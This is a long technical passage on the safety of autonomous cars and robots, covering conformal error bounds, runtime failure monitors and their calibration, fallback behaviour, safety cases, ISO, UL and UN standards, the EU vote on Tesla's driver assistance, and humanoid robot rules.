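Another approach measures the perception network's errors directly instead of modelling the camera. It calculates a conformal bound on those errors, and the reachability analysis allows for any error within the bound. A single bound for all states has to be wide enough for the hardest ones, so *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calculates separate bounds for different regions of the state space. For a car, the bound might be 1 metre when the obstacle is 10 metres away and 5 metres when it is 60 metres away. In the MountainCar task, this gave significantly smaller reachable sets than bounds that depend only on time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds a search for the regions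 that give the tightest bounds.

The result is a probabilistic guarantee rather than a proof for every image, but the errors can be measured with a real camera, so the developer doesn't have to trust a generative model. However, the test images must come from the conditions in which the car will drive. If the developer measures the errors in clear weather and the car then enters fog, the bound no longer holds. Another component has to detect the change while the car is moving, because the calculation that uses the bound can't.

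## Detecting unreliable input during operation

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the inputs or the controller can be trusted, for example by detecting that a car has entered fog. When the monitor raises an alarm, the machine switches to a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or alerting a person.

### What a monitor can check

A sensor monitor checks whether a sensor is degraded, for example because mud covers part of a lens. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether the input is unlike the training data. A failure predictor estimates whether the controller is about to fail.

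These checks can give different answers at the same moment. A car with clean cameras may come up behind a horse-drawn carriage, something that was not in its training data, and still follow it at a safe distance. A robot arm that has missed a cup by a centimetre receives images almost identical to those of a successful grasp, but is about to lift an empty gripper.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues raised a simulated robot's external camera by 10 centimetres partway through some runs. In a frame-assembly task, one controller succeeded in 77% of normal runs and 53% of runs with the moved camera. Even a monitor that detected this unusual input perfectly and stopped the robot each time would be a mediocre predictor of failure in this task. Out of 100 runs of each kind, it would catch 47 of the 70 failures but also stop 53 of the 130 runs that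 would have succeeded.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, a monitor designed to distinguish harmless novelty from impending failure. It combines a measure of how unusual recent observations are with a measure of how uncertain the controller's actions are.

### Sensor self-checks

The simplest self-checks do arithmetic on the image's pixel values. Many pixels at their maximum value suggest glare, a sudden loss of contrast suggests fog or a dirty lens, and an image that stays identical while the wheels turn suggests a frozen camera. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) follows this approach for blocked lenses and attaches diagnostic information to every alarm. It draws on the older idea of a self-validating sensor, which sends a validity status with each measurement.

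A trained network can recognise more kinds of damage. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a network that takes a single image and estimates the type and severity of the degradation, which regions are unreliable, and an overall health index. Real driving data rarely comes with such labels, so the researchers applied twelve artificial degradations to ordinary driving images. They then tested whether the index fell before an object detector began to fail. This is a better test than whether the network can name the degradation, because a warning just before impact is of little use, as Tesla's degradation detection shows. But artificial fog may differ from real fog, so the monitor itself can receive inputs unlike its training data.

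A health index also has to take the task into account. Mud on a camera lens may be harmless if it blocks only the sky, but it could hide a child if it blocks a crosswalk.

### Disagreement between sensors or models

Suppose a camera places the car ahead at 60 metres with a typical error of 3 metres, and a radar places it at 50 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two readings is

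√(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 metres

A difference of 10 metres is about three times the typical difference, and ordinary errors would produce one at least that large in about 1 of 600 readings. At 20 independent readings a second, that would cause a false alarm about every 30 seconds, so the monitor should raise an alarm only if the disagreement persists.

When two sensors disagree, either could be wrong, and both can be wrong even when they agree. The same applies to an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same job. Their answers tend to diverge on unfamiliar input, but they can all be wrong at once if they learned the same shortcut from the same recordings. Ensembles also multiply the computation, which is one reason Xu and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

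A monitor can also compare a controller's outputs with each other. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a driving model's planned path matches the manoeuvre in its written explanation. The tests of Alpamayo-R1 suggested that a change in the explanation can also be a warning sign.

A common check for robot arms compares successive plans. Each chunk of actions overlaps in time with the one before it, so a large difference in the overlap means the controller keeps changing its plan. But the check can miss a robot that has frozen, because its plans stay consistent. That may be why a simple version did worse than chance on a real arm in *SAFE* (2025), which compared many monitors for vision-language-action models.

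### Distance from familiar examples

A monitor can store a network's internal features from successful runs and measure how far a new observation lies from its nearest stored neighbours. If recordings of failed runs are also available, the score can be

score = distance to successful examples − distance to failed examples

The monitor works better on features than on raw pixels, because moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel but may barely change the features. However, like a latent safety filter, it can't distinguish a foggy road from a clear one if the network produces the same features for both.

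FAIL-Detect, the system that Xu and colleagues developed, uses only successful runs, because robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to record them all. Its best score comes from a network f trained to turn familiar observations into random noise of a standard size. For a new observation o, it computes

score = ‖o + f(o)‖²

Unfamiliar observations tend to produce higher scores. Computing the score took 0.04 seconds per step in one simulated task, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, an older monitor that compares 256 sampled plans at each step. Some of the scores the team tested made poor use of the images and depended mostly on simpler information, such as whether the gripper was open.

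### Choosing the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold the same way it sets the error bounds described earlier, but uses whole successful runs instead of single images. Suppose a developer has 99 such runs and will accept false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The developer records the highest score in each run, sorts the 99 values, and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold.

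If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with n runs and a target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 calibration runs, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires setting the threshold at the highest score. With fewer than 19, no threshold can guarantee 5%. In several experiments on real robots, Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 18 calibration runs, so the lowest rates they could guarantee were between 5.3% and 7.7%. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. If one particular threshold is set from 99 runs with a 5% target, its true false-alarm rate will usually be between about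 2% and 10%.

Calibration gives no guarantee about how many failures a monitor will miss, because it uses only successful runs. A monitor that outputs random numbers could be calibrated to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but it would miss 95% of failures.

When failures are rare, a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. If a robot makes 200 attempts a day and 2% fail, there are 4 failures and 196 successes. A monitor that catches 3 of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes will raise about 10 false alarms a day, and the people responsible may start to ignore its alarms.

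FAIL-Detect and SAFE let the threshold vary over the run. Suppose the score normally rises to 8 during a grasp and stays near 2 while the arm carries the object. A constant threshold has to be above 8, so it would miss a rise to 6 during carrying. In one simulated task, where a successful run took 151 steps, Xu and colleagues gave STAC a varying threshold, and its average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. In another task, the same change made STAC's alarms earlier but less accurate.

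The false-alarm limit fails when new runs don't resemble the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues tested real robots with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, and with a green towel when training had included only white and grey ones. When they used thresholds set under familiar conditions, most of the scores they tried flagged too many runs, in some cases including nearly all the successful ones. The robot often moved slowly or jerkily even when it succeeded, so the team suggests that some of these successes should perhaps count as failures. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a car that has just entered fog has no such runs.

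### How well failure predictors work

FAIL-Detect reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing would get 50%. If false alarms had stayed at the 5% target, 76% would mean it caught 57% of failures. These averages use whichever detection score did best in each setting, so a developer who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

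SAFE passes features from the last layer of a vision-language-action model to a small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, that scores how likely a run is to fail. This adds less than a millisecond per cycle. In the paper's simulations, the better of two versions gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time on tasks it had not been trained on, where chance is 50%. On a real arm, the figure was 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on unfamiliar ones. When SAFE was calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on others, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

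With one controller in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, long before a human reviewer saw a problem. This may be because some starting positions make failure nearly certain, but a monitor that only recognised difficult tasks would also raise alarms this early.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what the robot's next actions will do. One network scores the current camera images for signs of failure. Another predicts the image features that would result from the proposed actions, and the monitor scores those before the robot moves. Either score can trigger an alarm.

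The team compared monitors on ten simulated tasks and averaged the results over false-alarm targets from 5% to 25%. The following rates can be calculated from the combined measures it published. The alarm time is how far into the run, on average, the monitor flagged the failures it caught.

| Monitor | OpenVLA: failures caught | OpenVLA: false alarms | OpenVLA: alarm time | π0: failures caught | π0: false alarms | π0: alarm time |
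|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's best score | 30% | 24% | 37% | 84% | 12% | 35% |
| SAFE | 49% | 12% | 27% | 84% | 11% | 26% |
| FIPER | 69% | 7% | 73% | 85% | 12% | 43% |
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | 17% | 78% | 5% | 22% |

With OpenVLA, ReAP caught the most failures and caught them earliest, but it also raised the most false alarms, partly because each of its two parts has its own threshold. With an average target of 15% per part, false alarms from the two together can reach 30%. With π0, ReAP raised the fewest false alarms but caught slightly fewer failures than the other methods.

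On a real two-armed robot, ReAP and SAFE had balanced accuracies of 71% and 69% for folding cloth, 90% and 89% for stacking plates, and 80% and 68% for picking up cubes. Each task had only 40 test runs, so the differences for cloth and plates could easily be due to chance. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 68%, even though the team had calibrated the thresholds on successful runs of those tasks.

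*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors only the controller's actions. Its small network receives the disagreement between successive plans, the overall size of the planned movements, the time elapsed and a description of the task. Using only the first quarter of each run, it rated failed runs as more likely to fail than successful ones 74% of the time on unfamiliar simulated tasks, compared with 65% for SAFE. The actions may reveal hesitation similarly across tasks, while internal features also reflect the particular scene.

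A monitor that doesn't read internal features is also easier to reuse with another controller. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that monitors based on internal features can detect failure before it shows in the scene but need refitting for each controller. ReAP's balanced accuracy on π0 was 82% when Liu and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA's runs and 87% when they trained it on π0's.

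The best result in simulation comes from Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They split a controller's internal activity into features that each respond to few situations, and name those that reliably match a concept such as "bowl grasped". Their monitor raises an alarm when the pattern of active features differs from that in successful runs. For example, it may raise an alarm when the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not.

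With π0.5 in four simulated tasks, this monitor caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. But its alarm typically came 10 steps after the failure began, so it mostly detected failures rather than predicting them. On a real robot placing a pot and its lid on a stove, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be from about 39% to 94%. The simpler versions did not clearly do better than chance.

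Warning time is hard to measure because identifying the start of a failure depends partly on judgement. *FailureSpot* (2026) defines the start as the moment when a reviewer of the recording first notices a clear departure from the task. Reviewers could disagree about that moment if, for example, a robot misses a grasp three times and succeeds on the fourth.

All these monitors learn from task success, so they can treat a run that completes the task but hits someone as normal.

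### Acting on an alarm

SAFE and ReAP recorded alarms without letting them change what the robot did. This allowed a fair comparison of monitors, but it doesn't show that an alarm would have prevented harm. Whether it would have depends on the fallback and the time left to use it.

If the fallback is a human driver, the delay before braking includes the time the monitor takes to raise the alarm and the time the driver takes to respond. In driving-simulator experiments, people generally need a few seconds to take over, and longer if they have been looking at a phone. A driver can also grasp the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road.

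Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second. The monitor takes one second to detect unreliable input, the driver takes three seconds to respond, and the brakes then slow the car at 6 metres per second squared. The car travels 195 metres before it stops, or 285 metres if the driver takes six seconds. In either case, an alert 100 metres before a stopped lorry would come too late for the car to stop. In the Tempe crash, Uber's car alerted its operator about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

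The car can gain time by slowing down as soon as it alerts the driver. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared until the driver takes over, the stopping distances fall to 159 and 201 metres. Gentle braking also does less harm than a full stop when the alarm is false, so a developer can set a lower threshold for gentle braking than for a full stop.

The system can also switch to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor predicts the result of each command and replaces unsafe commands with those of a fallback controller that keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. The fallback still needs the lane's position. If fog obscures the camera that both controllers use to find the lane, switching doesn't restore the missing information.

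*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks recovery paths before using them and brakes conservatively if none passes. The paper acknowledges that this braking lacks the assurance of a checked path.

Stopping isn't always safe for a robot. A humanoid has to keep balancing, and an arm that stops while holding a pan of wax on a hotplate leaves the wax to overheat.

A car that stops in a live lane can be hit from behind. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Tesla Model 3 cars that were stationary in freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025, with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles struck both, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla redacted its accounts of the crashes,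 so the public doesn't know why the cars had stopped or whether a fallback was involved.

Pulling onto the shoulder avoids this danger, but the car has to detect where the shoulder is and whether anyone is standing there. It should therefore start to pull over while its view is only partly degraded, which again requires an early alarm.

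## Safety cases, standards and regulation

Before a self-driving car goes on the road, someone has to judge whether its monitor, planner and fallback are good enough together. Developers increasingly set out that judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes that a company give regulators a description of the vehicles and their operation, a safety analysis, test results, evidence of how it manages safety, and an explanation of why all this is enough. Without that explanation, a regulator can't easily tell whether the tests covered the dangerous situations.

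### A safety case for a camera in fog

For a driverless car that finds obstacles with cameras, "the car can always stop within the distance at which its cameras detect a stopped vehicle" is a more useful claim than "the car is safe in fog", which is too vague to test.

The maker then states the conditions in which the car may drive itself, called the operational design domain. Even if these include visibility of at least 100 metres, the car can enter thicker fog at full speed, just as a Waymo car in Atlanta reached deep water before any official warning.

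The maker therefore also lists triggering conditions, the features of a situation that can set off the failure. Besides the fog bank, these could include headlights reflecting off droplets at night, low sun behind thin mist, and condensation on the lens. Each step of the argument then needs its own evidence:

| Step | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor recognises fog within two seconds | Recordings of real fog with measured visibility | Fog elsewhere may be patchier or differently lit |
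| The cameras detect a stopped vehicle at the assumed distance | Track tests in artificial fog | A dark trailer may be harder to detect than the test vehicle |
| The planner slows the car enough | Closed-loop simulation | Simulated fog may leave cues that real fog removes |
| The car reaches a safe place to stop | Road tests of the fallback | The same fog may hide the shoulder |

Some danger remains even if every step works. Suppose the car is travelling at 90 km/h when it enters fog with 50 metres of visibility, where the highest safe speed is the 78 km/h calculated earlier. If the monitor takes two seconds to respond and the car then slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it covers almost 90 metres before it reaches the safe speed. The car could not avoid a stopped lorry that came into view during that stretch.

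The maker could speed up the monitor, lower the car's speed where fog is common, or argue that a lorry is very unlikely to be in that stretch. It could also add a radar, but the safety case would then also have to claim that the car brakes for a vehicle that only the radar detects. A network trained mostly in clear weather may give the radar almost no weight. Supporting the claim would require closed-loop tests in which fog hides the vehicle from the cameras but not from the radar.

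### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults, covers a broken camera, but a working camera that can't see through fog falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ISO 21448 covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or components that don't perform well enough. Fog can involve both, if nobody specified what the car should do in it and the cameras can't see far enough.

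Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. The published edition dates from 2022, and a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles and covers training data in more detail. Developers set safety requirements for a dataset, check the data against them and analyse the possible effects of any gaps. In the fog example, they might require recordings in several fog densities, with and without stopped vehicles, on many roads. If all the fog recordings came from one road, a network could learn to slow down for that road instead of for fog.

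UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition dates from 2023, covers the safety case itself. It lists many topics for developers and independent assessors to address, including sensor limits and training data. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show during operation that a claim in the safety case is false. In the fog example, the company could count how often a car is already within its stopping distance when it first detects a stopped vehicle. This would reveal a problem long before there were enough crashes to measure.

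AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the safety argument for a single machine-learning component, from its safety requirements through to deployment. Its users have to justify the claim that the training data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Fog makes accurate labelling difficult because a person labelling the images can't mark a car that the fog hides, so the developer needs the car's position from another source, such as radar or satellite positioning. A companion method from York, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, covers the whole machine and its surroundings.

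### Three million kilometres of fog

The most direct evidence would be a long record of driving in fog without a crash. Suppose the chance of a crash is p in each kilometre and the kilometres are independent. The chance of driving n kilometres without a crash is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives

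p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that there is fewer than one crash per million kilometres in fog takes 3 million kilometres of driving in fog. If fog makes up 1% of driving, that means 300 million kilometres overall. A hundred test cars each driving 100,000 kilometres a year would need 30 years.

The car also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true rate is half a crash per million kilometres, it has only a 22% chance of completing the 3 million kilometres without a crash. One crash during the test raises the required distance in fog to about 4.7 million kilometres. Fifty cars in the same fog bank don't provide fifty independent tests, and a major software update makes the earlier record less relevant.

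The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, said in June 2026 that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the company's driver-assistance software "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. If "relevant incidents" covers every crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is one per 8 million kilometres. But if only 1% of the 24 million kilometres was in fog, the bound for fog is one crash per 80,000 kilometres. The record also includes drivers' corrections, so it can't show how safely the software would drive alone.

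### Targeted tests and simulation

The road would be clear for most of those 3 million kilometres. If a car in fog comes upon a stopped vehicle once every 10,000 kilometres, the whole distance includes about 300 such encounters, which engineers could stage on a test track instead. If the car passes all 300, the same formula gives a chance of less than 1% that it fails an encounter. That corresponds to less than one crash from this cause per million kilometres driven in fog.

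The saving depends on the assumed frequency. If cars in fog actually encounter a stopped vehicle every 2,000 kilometres, the same test result is consistent with five crashes per million kilometres. The staged encounters also have to be as varied as real ones, since 300 trials with the same white van provide little evidence about a dark trailer. Engineers can only stage triggering conditions they have thought of.

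Simulation makes it easy to vary test conditions, but every run shares the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulated cameras detect a stopped vehicle at 60 metres and the real ones at 45. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a simulated car could stop in time from speeds up to 86 km/h. A real car travelling at 86 km/h would hit the vehicle at about 48 km/h. More simulated runs wouldn't reveal the error, so engineers have to repeat some of the scenarios on a track and compare the detection distances.

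The new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to show that their simulations and their track and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Assessors also run confirmatory tests, which may be virtual. They may choose the test scenarios using the manufacturer's description of the system and the claims in its safety case, under guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An assessor who relied only on these could miss the same hazards the manufacturer missed.

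### Recall or prior approval

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and those standards don't test how driving software performs in fog. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall once problems appear. This system lets companies fix faults quickly, as when Waymo changed its maps on the day floodwater swept away one of its cars. But the public remains at risk from any fault while the agency gathers evidence, and its investigation of how Teslas perform in low visibility has lasted more than two years.

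Under prior approval, an authority examines the system before sale. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles set performance requirements and tests, and require the manufacturer to show in documents that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For driver assistance, TechCentral.ie reports that a European authority tests every update before release and can refuse it. An authority could therefore block an update that made a warning easier to miss, but testing can also delay an update that fixes a fault.

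The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two matching sets of rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026, CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. One set falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, and the other under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada and has no mutual recognition. Both sets rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

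Draft UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force as of December 5, 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified members on July 30 that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. With 62 members, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027, which is unlikely because every member that voted in June supported it.

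The 1998 version doesn't change US law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country either starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text or explains in writing why it can't. In October, NHTSA sent the UN group a list of potential chapters, including one on the safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). American regulators may therefore use safety cases more, even if they keep self-certification.

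### The European vote on Tesla

The UN rules on automated driving don't cover Tesla's system, which the company now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, because a driver has to supervise it. Popa reports that RDW approved it in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171. RDW also used an exemption for new technology that doesn't comply with existing rules, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*. RDW kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how it tested the cameras in fog or glare.

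A committee of EU member states will discuss extending the approval to the whole bloc on December 15, and may vote on it. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. The twelve states that already allow the system have 28.6%, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Germany, which supports approval, would raise this to 47.1%. Adding France would make 14 states with 62.4%, just short of both thresholds. Without France, supporters would need states with nearly half the combined population of the 13 others that are undecided or opposed.

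TechCentral.ie reports that France has refused to authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag reports that the French government has not made its position public. According to the Danish road authority, if the EU rejects the request, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, as would the other national approvals. The published objections mostly concern speeding and driver attention. Tesla has agreed with Germany to let drivers set the car to at most 10% above the speed limit, down from 50%.

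### Humanoids without a cage

Rules for humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. According to BSI, the British standards body, the existing ISO standards leave a gap. The standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

ISO is drafting a standard to fill this gap, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. A committee draft was under review in mid-2026, and ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a show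 like the one where a Unitree G1 kicked a man in the face.

Manufacturers are introducing robots without waiting for the standard. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without the barriers its predecessors needed, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It can stop or sit down when its sensors detect someone nearby. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that the robot weighs 129 kilograms and that the first customers should get it in the first half of 2027.

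A separate safety controller triggers these responses, which should protect people from many errors in the controller that performs the task. But if a stack of boxes hides a person from every sensor, the safety controller will not respond to that person either. Agility and NVIDIA plan to check the safety software against several industrial standards before an outside body certifies it. Until it is certified, working safely alongside people remains a design goal and a company claim.

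Falling remains a problem for humanoids. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. This reduces the area where the robot can land but doesn't protect someone right beside it. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheels with a heavy base. According to Mint, makers of humanoids told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, but most of these robots have so far worked behind barriers or in small numbers.

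*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less attention to standards and cybersecurity.

China has set numerical limits for humanoid robots early. Its first six national standards for them take effect on April 1, 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, and require body readings at least 200 times a second and a whole-body control cycle of at most 20 milliseconds. These limits are easy to check, but they don't address the main dangers. A robot 1.8 metres tall can hit someone 1.8 metres away when it topples, however slowly it was walking. And a controller that runs 50 times a second meets the 20-millisecond limit even if it makes the robot thrash when its feet leave the ground.

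### Should a standard limit dependence?

One criticism of car standards is that they prescribe a process but don't limit how much a controller may depend on an unreliable input. A company could document every step and still approve a planner that barely uses its cameras.

The drafting of the UN guidance gives this criticism some support. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that a subgroup considered several ways to assess criticality in testing, reached no consensus, and proposed to give no further guidance. Another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as a simplification, removed references to statistical methods for deciding how many fallback tests are enough. Manufacturers would then have to justify the number themselves, and one authority might accept 20 tests where another expects 300.

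Defenders reply that no single metric would fit every system. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have assessors judge each safety case on its own merits, given the system and its operating conditions. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance requirements to prescriptive ones. The experiments on observation dependence support this view, because the right amount of dependence varies with the input and the scene. A controller that ignored its cameras would also meet an upper limit on dependence.

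A regulator could instead limit what the car does in a stated situation. For example, it could require a car that enters fog with 50 metres of visibility to slow to 78 km/h within three seconds. The same limit would apply to cars with or without radar. The car in the earlier example would fail, because detection takes two seconds and gentle braking brings the total to almost 3.7 seconds.

The UN rules already refer to the safety level of a "competent and careful human driver", who would slow down in fog. But under a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies that level, so two companies could choose different speeds for the same fog. A fixed test would remove that freedom, though assessors would have to vary the fog and the obstacle so that manufacturers couldn't tune their cars to one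 published scenario.
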